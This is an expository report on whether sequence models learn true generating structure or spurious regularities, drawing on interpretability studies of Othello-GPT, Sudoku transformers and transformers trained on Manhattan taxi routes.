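# Whether Sequence Models Learn Real Structure or Spurious Regularities from Their Training Data

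## What a model can learn from predicting the next token

A sequence model is a computer program that takes the first part of a sequence and estimates what comes next. The sequence can be a sentence, a list of chess moves, the turns of a taxi ride or the coordinates of a planet. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are sequence models of text, and much of their ability comes from training on this task. Researchers disagree about what models learn from it. A model can predict well because it has learned the rule that produced the data, because it relies on a pattern that merely coincided with that rule, or because it reproduces examples it has stored. On familiar inputs, the output may look the same in all three cases, so a good score there does not show which one is true.

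### Tokens, transformers and the loss

Developers first split each sequence into tokens, the items the model handles one at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word in text, and usually a single move in the record of a board game. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention combines information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations. At the end, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example of "The food was", after which a model could assign high probabilities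 to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland".

Next-token prediction trains a model to give high probability to the token that comes next. The training program runs a sequence through the model, collects a prediction at every position and compares the predictions with the same sequence shifted by one token, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. In base 2, the penalty is 0 bits for a probability of one, 1 bit for one half and 3 bits for one eighth, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole dataset.

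This average penalty, the cross-entropy loss, splits into two parts. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the process behind the data produces the sequence $x$, and $q(x)$ for the probability that the model gives it:

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence } D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy measures how inherently unpredictable the data are. No model's loss can fall below it, so *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle physics study, treats it as the irreducible loss. Training can reduce only the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the model's distribution equals the true one.

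This does not guarantee that a good enough model learns the true process. One reason is that developers never have $p$, only a finite sample from it. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that a network able to represent any function would minimise its training loss by reproducing how often each token followed each context in the training data. Most long contexts occur only once, so this would amount to reciting the dataset. Real networks often do something more useful, and limited capacity does not fully explain why. Favero (2025) notes in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that networks with enough capacity to fit completely random labels still generalise well when the data have structure.

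The other weakness would remain even with infinite data. Every term of the divergence carries the factor $p(x)$, so a sequence that never appears in the data adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model does with it. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules define these strings: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule and so has probability zero in the data, but a model can still complete it so that the counts match. On eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule, the transformer matched the counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. They then trained two more models with an extra training signal, helpful for one and poisoned for the other. All three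 models reached the same minimal test loss, but how often they matched the counts differed widely.

So something other than the loss produced the 43.7%. This is usually called inductive bias, a learner's tendency towards certain kinds of rule when several rules fit the data. It comes from the architecture, the training algorithm and the starting weights, and a loss curve does not show it.

Reizinger and colleagues take an idealised data distribution that supports in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) and prove that another distribution, as close to it in divergence as one likes, lacks the ability. The second distribution changes the answers only after long prompts of examples, which are so rare that the change barely affects the divergence. The result holds even if the web contains a bit of everything and hardly any prompt to a large language model has a probability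 of exactly zero, because these prompts only have to be rare. The proof shows that a model can fit the data this closely without learning in context, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

### Structure, spurious regularity and memorisation

Real structure is the rule or hidden state that generates the data, so it still holds for inputs unlike those in training. A spurious regularity is a pattern that helps prediction on the training data but fails when the conditions that produced it change. A model memorises when it stores information about particular training examples that no general rule would supply. Researchers have tried to measure the amount of this information in bits. Inputs are in distribution if they come from the same process as the training data, and out of distribution otherwise.

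Statisticians define spuriousness more narrowly, as correlation without causation, but machine learning researchers mostly do not use it that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation carries over to unseen data. Relevance to the task was a criterion in 104 papers.

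The looser usage has some merit, and Bell and Wang's best example is the tide. Tidal range is correlated with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But it is stable, and a model that forecasts tides from the brightness of the night sky might do reasonably well, though it would fail if someone put a floodlight next to the light meter. Whether the pattern counts as real or spurious therefore depends on whether someone wants to forecast tides on a dark coast or understand what causes them.

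Bell and Wang's medical example is similar. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The token's placement differs slightly between hospitals, and disease rates differ too. Although the token is worthless as a sign of pneumonia at a fourth hospital, it is the right feature to use for identifying which hospital took the picture.

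The phrase "inputs unlike the training ones" in the definition of real structure covers an enormous range, and no rule holds under every possible change. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which changes they mean. A claim that a model has learned something spurious is therefore incomplete until it specifies the change that breaks the pattern.

### A walker on five positions

The difference between predicting well and knowing the rule is easy to compute in a toy case. A walker moves along a line of five positions. At each step it goes left, stays or goes right, choosing with equal probability among the moves available. It cannot go left from position 1 or right from position 5. The model receives the starting position and the moves so far, and predicts the next move.

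The state of a sequence is everything about its past that matters for its future. The walker's state is its current position, because the route it took to get there doesn't affect what it can do next.

| Position | Legal next moves | Share of time in the long run | "Left, left" possible? | "Right, right" possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | 2/13 | no | yes |
| 2 | left, stay, right | 3/13 | no | yes |
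| 3 | left, stay, right | 3/13 | yes | yes |
| 4 | left, stay, right | 3/13 | yes | no |
| 5 | left, stay | 2/13 | yes | no |

In the long run, the walker spends time at each position in proportion to the number of moves open there, so it is at one of the ends 4/13 of the time. A predictor that ignores position and gives each move a probability of one third puts a third of its probability on an illegal move when the walker is at an end, and none otherwise. Its average probability on illegal moves is therefore 4/13 × 1/3, or about 10%. A test of legality would score it at about 90%, though it encodes nothing about a line with two ends. That 90% is a null value, the score a model would get if it lacked the ability under test. A predictor that always answers "stay" contains even less information about the walk, yet it never predicts an illegal move.

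The loss does better than the legality test here. "Always stay" has an infinite loss because it gives zero probability to moves that keep happening. The predictor that ignores position has a loss of 1.58 bits per move, while the entropy of the walk, which is the lowest loss any predictor can achieve, is about 1.40 bits. Ignoring the walker's position therefore adds only about 0.18 bits per move to the loss.

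Larger domains can make the problem much worse. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a guesser that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of all states, because columns are rarely full.

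A perfect next-move predictor has to distinguish only three classes of position: the left end, the right end and everything between. Positions 2, 3 and 4 form a single class because they offer the same moves with the same probabilities. Predicting two steps ahead requires distinguishing all five positions, because "left, left" is impossible from 2 and "right, right" is impossible from 4.

The predictor still has to notice when the walker reaches an end, which requires keeping count of the moves. Vafa and colleagues prove more generally that if a model identifies the legal next tokens exactly after every possible sequence, it has recovered all the states and transitions, at least as far as its outputs go. A model that is only nearly right may not have recovered them. A transformer also reprocesses the whole history at each step, so it can work out the position, reduce it to one of the three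 classes, and discard the exact position before it produces an output.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on random walks across a two-dimensional grid. The walks had to end at a set point after 20 steps, and in one version obstacles gave three different squares the same next-move probabilities. The transformers reached the best possible loss. Right after the attention step, a linear function could read the walker's coordinates from their activations, and later layers turned these coordinates into next-move probabilities. Recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes a sequence one token at a time, reached the same loss without a separate stage for position. How a network represents position therefore depends on its architecture as well as its data. These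 networks had only one or two layers and saw at most eight moves, so the result shows only that such representations can form. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues adapted trained models to new tasks on simple lattices and found that the models tended to rely on the set of legal moves instead of the position.

### What counts as a world model

From here on, a world model means an internal representation of a domain's states and the moves between them, which the model uses to predict. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed criteria for this that experimenters can check. The criteria cover only the states, and the researchers left the effects of moves for later work. The basic requirement is that a simple function, usually linear, can compute a simplified description of the world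 from the network's activations.

That condition alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add others. The world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can extract the same description directly from the input. It is *emergent* only if no simple function can extract it from the output, since otherwise the task itself would require the network to have it. It is *causal* if the description also accounts for some aspect of the network's output. It may also be *local*, meaning that it works for only some inputs, which they suspect is the best we can expect from a general-purpose system.

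The walker's position fails one of the conditions because a linear function can compute it from the raw list of moves. It equals the starting position plus the number of moves to the right minus the number to the left. Finding the position inside a network with a linear probe would therefore not show that the network had learned anything. The same objection applies to the coordinates on the grid for walks of a fixed length. The walker's position does pass the test for emergence, since the next-move probabilities are identical at positions 2, 3 and 4.

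Vafa, Chen and colleagues define recovery entirely by which sequences a model can generate. Li and colleagues disagree, because a lookup table could give perfect predictions for tic-tac-toe, and calling the table a model of the game seems unhelpful. They are right about tic-tac-toe, but the objection is weaker for larger domains. Nobody can store a table of every possible taxi route or Othello game, so a system that got all of them right would need a more compact method. Real networks rarely get everything right, however. Li and colleagues think many of them combine a partial world model with assorted rules of thumb, in which case a yes-or-no verdict misses most of what is interesting.

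### The kinds of test and where each is weak

The easiest test is to give the model unusual inputs, such as detours or board positions that never occur in ordinary play, and see whether its predictions still follow the rule. The test is limited because someone has to choose the inputs, and a failure on one kind of change is weak evidence of how the model handles another.

Researchers with access to a network's activations often use probes, which are small separate models trained to read a quantity, such as a position, from those activations. Probes can find information that the network never uses, because activations have so many dimensions that some linear function will often pick out a simple fact about the world by chance. To address this, researchers can intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. In the standard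 example, which Li and colleagues retell, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at different values made the network produce negative or positive text. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, so editing one layer may not be enough.

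Vafa, Chang and colleagues test how a model adapts to new tasks. They train it further on a few examples whose answers depend only on the supposed state, then look at how it answers the remaining examples. If its inductive bias follows the state, it should give the same answer for sequences that lead to the same state and usually different answers for sequences that lead to different states. The weakness of this test is that the extra training changes the model. Reizinger and colleagues point out that two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same further training, so a poor result may reflect how the weights encode a function more than which function they encode.

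Few outsiders can inspect the training data of large language models, so researchers also test these models on questions written after the developers collected the data, or on old questions with the names and numbers changed. This guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. But a model may score lower on the new questions either because the old ones were in its training data or because the new ones are harder.

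## A model trained on Othello moves and the board it represents

Othello is the most studied test case for this question because its hidden state is a board that never appears in the list of moves. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Later moves elsewhere on the board can therefore change a disc's colour many times.

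In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The input does not specify that C4 is next to B4, that discs have colours or that there is a board.

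### Two sets of games

The researchers trained separate copies of the network on two datasets. The championship set came from about 140,000 games between strong human players, 80% of which they used for training. The synthetic set had 20 million games of random legal moves. Random players have no strategy, so a model can learn only the rules from their games, and the best possible predictor gives equal probability to every legal move. Predicting the championship games well also requires knowing which legal moves a good player would choose.

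| | Synthetic games | Championship games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games used for training | 20 million | about 112,000 | none |
| Top prediction is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% | 93.29% |
| Lowest error of a linear probe for disc colour | 20.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Lowest error of a nonlinear probe for disc colour | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

Beating the untrained network shows little, since a guesser that only avoided occupied squares would probably beat it too. But such a guesser could not come close to an error rate of 0.01%. The model trained on championship games did worse, and the experiment doesn't show why, because that model had less than a hundredth of the data and predicting its games well also took a different skill.

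Scoring only the top prediction is lenient, because a network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the synthetic copy gave to illegal moves and averaged it over 1,000 games. The average stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58, when only a few squares are empty.

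Li and colleagues also checked whether the network had simply memorised games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. The new copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. The test sequences were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised them. The researchers acknowledge that different sequences can lead to the same board, but the network is given only moves, not boards. However, the remaining three quarters of the games contain the same small patterns of discs, so a network that had learned many of these patterns could also pass the test.

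### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the network by training probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. Linear probes did better than always answering "empty", which is wrong about 47% of the time, but they were barely more accurate on the trained networks than on an untrained one. Probes with one hidden layer had an error of 1.7% on the network trained on synthetic games. They were wrong about a quarter of the time on the untrained network, so they could not have been working out the board by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

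They then tested whether the network uses this board to choose moves. They gave it part of a game, picked one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to the opposite colour. They repeated the edit at every later layer, because otherwise those layers tended to restore the disc's original colour. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both legal moves missing from the predictions and illegal moves included in them.

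Across 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the edits had done nothing. Across another 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because no game in any dataset could have contained those boards, so the network must have been applying something general about how discs make moves legal.

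Editing also showed that the training games affect how a network uses the board it represents. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on synthetic games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, which makes sense because a move's strength depends on more of the board than its legality does.

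### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents the board linearly. Earlier linear probes had missed this because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. On the model trained on synthetic games, linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white.

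Suppose one number in the activations is positive when a square holds a disc of the player to move and negative when it holds the opponent's. On black's turn, a positive number means a black disc, and on white's turn it means a white one. A linear probe for black discs has to give this number the same weight on every turn, so whatever it gets right on black's turns it gets wrong on white's. A nonlinear probe can take account of whose turn it is and reverse the sign. The nonlinear probes used in 2022 were making this correction, so the network's representation of the board looked more complicated than it was.

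The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector at each layer, pointing in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for the chosen square, instead of making many small adjustments. Flipping a disc this way led to 0.10 errors per board, about as good as the older method. Erasing a disc led to 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 before.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some piece of information. It shows only that this type of probe could not recover the particular variable it was trained to predict. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that codes discs as "mine" and "yours" can use one set of rules on every turn, although a person looking at the board would naturally see black and white. Nanda and colleagues, whose own result illustrates the problem, warn against projecting our preconceptions onto networks.

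A linear function can tell which squares are empty directly from the list of moves, because a square stays occupied once someone plays there. Under the criteria described in the previous section, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count this part of the board as learned. The colours of the discs do meet the criteria, because they depend on the whole chain of captures.

Nanda and colleagues also found a sign that the network does not always compute the board before the legal moves. From about move 30, it sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. The board still mattered in these positions, since editing it led to only 0.112 errors, against 1.988 without an edit. They suggested that the network also has simpler shortcuts for late positions, where most empty squares are legal moves.

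### A bag of heuristics

The probes show that the network represents the board state but reveal little about how it computes that state. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons and concluded that the network probably uses many separate local rules. They presented this as a best guess in an interim report and could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

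The main example is a neuron in the second layer. It becomes active when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the colour of the player who has just moved. This is a sensible guess, because the disc on A4 may well have trapped those on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the neuron also becomes active when B4 or C4 still belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The rule also applies only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

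The next stage, from board to legal moves, looked similar. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal in Othello. In three of the later layers, neurons that were each tied to a single move detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, regardless of which moves had been played. Lin and colleagues suspect that these "clock neurons" make the model less likely to predict corner and edge squares early in the game, when moves there are rarely legal.

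One well-understood rule for A4 is weak evidence that the model uses many such rules. The longer case study of this example, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, presents that broader claim as a hypothesis to verify. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, later searched for such rules automatically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a small decision tree, a flowchart of up to four questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

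To test whether these neurons do what the trees describe, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, either of which would make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons that matched the first pattern, then compared positions containing only the first pattern with positions containing only the second. Excluding the 12 squares around the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern and 0.76% of positions with the second. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do follow the rules in the trees. But the network usually still predicted the move without the matching neurons, so it must have other ways to do so.

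*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) proposes, as a rough approximation, that the model's attention layers copy each square's colour from earlier moves. Maar also tested and disproved a theory of how the feed-forward layers compute which discs flip, and took the result as mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons carry out the rules.

### Whether local rules can be real structure

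A "bag of heuristics" can still capture real structure. Lin and colleagues were contrasting it with a short algorithm, and a rule can be real even if the model doesn't use a short algorithm to compute it. Commenters on their post gave a good reason to expect something like a bag in any transformer. A person would replay the game and update the board after each move, which can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also cannot start from the board it computed for the previous move, because by the layer at which it could read that finished board, it should already have finished the current one. It therefore has to do much of the work in parallel, using incomplete results.

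Another commenter compared the network with an electronic circuit for addition, which also consists of many small logical operations with no visible algorithm. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the local rules. If it could, the rules would amount to one algorithm carried out in parallel.

The second stage of Othello-GPT comes close to this. The 1,036 patterns are every combination of a square, a direction and a number of trapped discs that fits on the board, and a move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present. The full list is the legality rule written out for an 8 × 8 board. It would not cover a larger board, but the network has no tokens for the extra squares. The edits that produce impossible boards support this reading, because they test the step from board to moves on boards far from the training data.

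They don't test how the network gets from the moves to the board, where the case for real structure is weaker. The A4 rule is a guess that depends on other neurons to correct its mistakes. If Lin and colleagues are right about the clock neurons, these are a spurious regularity in the sense used here, because they rely on how quickly random games usually spread towards the edges and would mislead the network in a game that reached the edges unusually fast. The errors also grow late in the game, when there are the most captures to track. Lin and colleagues proposed checking whether failing heuristics cause these errors, but nobody has shown that they do.

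Othello-GPT seems to have learned more than surface statistics, though not the exact rules of Othello. It appears to have learned the legality rule almost completely and a good approximation of how the board changes.

### When a network needs the board

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, later tested how much of this depends on Othello by changing the rules of the game while keeping the transformer and its training fixed. In one version, players could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. In another, trapped discs no longer changed colour. A third combined both changes. Probes could recover the board well in every version, but each simplification made editing the model's representation of the board less effective.

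This is easy to understand for the version that keeps the usual placement rule but drops the flipping. Every game then fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's colour follows from its square and doesn't need to be tracked. The version with easier placement and normal flipping is more surprising, because the legal moves still depend on the full board, yet edits worked much worse than in ordinary Othello. Flips are rarer in this version, at 0.27 discs per move instead of 2.2. Brodjian and colleagues argue that a network compresses the move history into a board only when prediction puts enough pressure on it to do so. Ordinary Othello may therefore be an unusually favourable case.

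Othello-GPT is trained only to predict next moves, yet it also represents squares that have no effect on the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes this to two side effects of training. The network computes some things early because later predictions will need them, and it uses the same weights at every point in the game, so a computation that helps at one point also runs at others. The paper also describes the model's representation of the board as fragile, especially where different boards allow the same moves. It cites tests that this report discusses later, along with the taxi routes and planetary orbits.

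There is also some evidence that the model's representations of the 64 squares are related. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, used probes that treat the square and the colour as separate components and found structure shared by the individual directions. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one transformer on several versions of the game. The model used largely the same representation of the board for all of them, and a probe trained on one version could be used to edit the represented board in another.

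### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

In Othello, the right unit of analysis was the single square, although the colours had to be relabelled. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found that the single cell was the wrong unit for a network trained on Sudoku. They trained an eight-layer transformer on the step-by-step solutions of 2.7 million puzzles. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The network filled in 97.5% of new grids without a mistake.

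The researchers probed the network right after it had read the clues. Linear probes for the digit in each cell never got above 80% accuracy. But in the middle layers, probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect, and so were probes for which digits could still go in an empty cell. For the same digit, the directions of these last probes were similar for two cells in the same row, more similar for two cells that shared both a row and a box, and almost entirely different for unrelated cells. The network seems to work out the options for a cell from facts about its row, column and box, which are all that the rules of Sudoku refer to.

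Had Kniazev and Fijalkow probed only the cells, they might have concluded that the network represented the grid poorly. Even with the perfect scores, this world model does not count as learned by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because a linear function could recover both the cell contents and the row, column and box facts directly from the list of clues. The same reasoning applied to the walker's position in the previous section. The result is interesting because it shows which facts remained easy to decode from the network and which became less clear.

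The network also uses these facts, which is better evidence. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activations as if the digit the network was about to place were already in the cell's row, column and box. When they edited the middle layers, the network's top choice changed in 99% of cases. At two of these layers, the new choice was a valid placement on the original grid about three quarters of the time, so the edit had not simply scrambled the computation.

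The last step of the computation looks much like the bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT. The final layer has 91 neurons that each activate when only one digit can go in a particular cell, and together they cover all 81 cells. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount, so it does not determine which digit is chosen. Earlier layers have already ranked the right digit first in 98.77% of cases. When a grid had two such cells, switching off the neurons for one of them lowered the probability of filling that cell by 0.59 on average, and the network mostly filled the other cell instead. This is one network trained on one kind of puzzle, but it combines purely local detectors with an underlying representation organised by the rules of the game.

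## Taxi routes and the street map of Manhattan

The hidden state of a taxi ride is simpler than that of an Othello game, because only the taxi's current intersection and its destination matter for the rest of the ride. But the map is much larger and less regular than an Othello board. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. In 2024 they trained transformers on routes through this network and concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Two years later, another group examined the best model's activations and found an almost complete map.

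### Three sets of routes

Vafa and colleagues started with real taxi trips from early 2014. The records contain only the pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers had to fill in the turns. They wrote each ride as a starting intersection, a destination, a list of compass directions such as north or southwest, and an end marker.

The researchers made three datasets. In the shortest-path set, every trip takes the shortest route. For the noisy shortest-path set, they added random delays to the streets, as traffic would, and recomputed the routes under 50 sets of delays. The random-walk set does not use the trips. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns for 3 to 100 steps, and the destination given at the start is the intersection where the walk ends.

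The models looked good on the usual tests. For start and destination pairs not in the training data, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. Their top prediction was almost always a legal turn. A linear probe on the last layer also identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 91% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained transformer.

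### Comparing what can follow two routes

Vafa and colleagues thought these tests were too easy, so they based a stricter one on the theory of finite automata. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which state each token leads to. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. The difference may appear only after several turns, and for some of the walker's positions it appeared only after two steps. A test that looks one turn ahead misses such differences.

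Write $L(q)$ for the continuations that are legal from state $q$, and $L_m(s)$ for those the model accepts after a route $s$, meaning that it gives every turn a probability above 1%. The boundary $B(q_1,q_2)$ contains the shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. The model's own boundary $B_m(s_1,s_2)$ contains the shortest continuations that it accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, where the two routes lead to $q_1$ and $q_2$. Two scores compare them:

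$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B(q_1,q_2)\cap(L_m(s_1)\setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m(s_1,s_2)\cap(L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m(s_1,s_2)|}$$

The *distinction* test computes recall and precision for routes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

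The *compression* test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are valid after both routes, so the true boundary is empty and any difference in which continuations the model accepts is an error. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route, then checked the probability the model gave each turn when the same continuations followed the other route. The pair failed if any turn had a probability of 1% or less.

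| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The random-walk model tells different states apart almost perfectly, but when two routes lead to the same state, it treats them as different half the time. It scored 100% on compression when the continuations were only one turn long, so the errors come from longer continuations. The compression score also depends heavily on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.79 in a smaller sample, while both distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or higher.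 No threshold gave a perfect result, so they call the conclusion stable, but a model that scores 0.79 is much closer to the map than one that scores 0.46.

These tests have another problem when applied to the shortest-path models. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that wastes time, because such turns never occur in the data, so it would do badly on distinction recall even if it had learned the whole map. The low scores show that these models do not generate every legal route, something their training never rewarded.

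Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two copies of Othello-GPT. The copy trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, compared with 0.00 and 0.27 for the copy trained on championship games. They also tested language models on logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

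### Drawing the map and forcing detours

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes to show the errors visually. They sampled 6,400 pairs of start and destination and had the model generate a route for each. Their program kept the real intersections in place and used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the program added the false street that made the largest number of the following turns legal. The random-walk model's map had streets labeled northwest that pointed east, and others that needed flyovers to cross other streets.

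A model with a perfect map could also produce false streets if it occasionally output the wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues checked this by taking valid routes and changing a random turn in about as many of them as the model had got wrong. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. This control is useful but covers only errors spread at random.

In their last test, they forced the models to take detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The replacement was either random or the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns at random made about a third of the shortest-path model's routes invalid. The random-walk model was hardly affected until they replaced most of its turns. When they replaced three quarters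 of its turns with the least likely legal one, it still produced a valid route 51% of the time.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The published test used detours rather than street closures, and the 67% figure fits the models trained on shortest paths. The random-walk model's routes were still 99% valid at a 1% detour rate. The article also reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but the random-walk model failed only at unrealistically high detour rates.

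### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argued in *World Modeling in Transformers* that wrong turns cannot show whether a model has a bad map or has lost its place on a good one. They looked for the map in the activations of the random-walk model. For each intersection, they computed a vector by averaging the activations over many visits and subtracting the overall average. They could then locate the taxi on new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations.

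This worked best at layer 18 of 48, where it identified the right intersection, out of about 4,500, 99.7% of the time. For 99.6% of intersections, it was right on at least 90% of visits.

Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this position by editing it. For each test, they chose two intersections that were both one turn from the same destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector from the activations at layer 11 and added the vector of the second. If the network uses the position, its next turn should be the right one for the second intersection. This happened in 93% of a sample of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections and never without an edit. Across all the cases they could construct, the edit worked in more than half of cases for 94% of intersections.

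Running each intersection's vector through the network's output layer gave exactly the set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the network had learned where each street leads, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's vector, gave the network a turn, and recorded which intersections' vectors became more active. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection. These probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

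The evidence for the streets is a little weaker than for the intersections. The vectors also encode latitude and longitude, so a probe could perhaps get some answers right from the coordinates one block north, whether or not the network represents a street there. The two street tests also disagree on other models. In one smaller model, the insertion test score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% over most of its training, while the probe score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probes, because the insertion test gives the network only one past position where it normally uses many.

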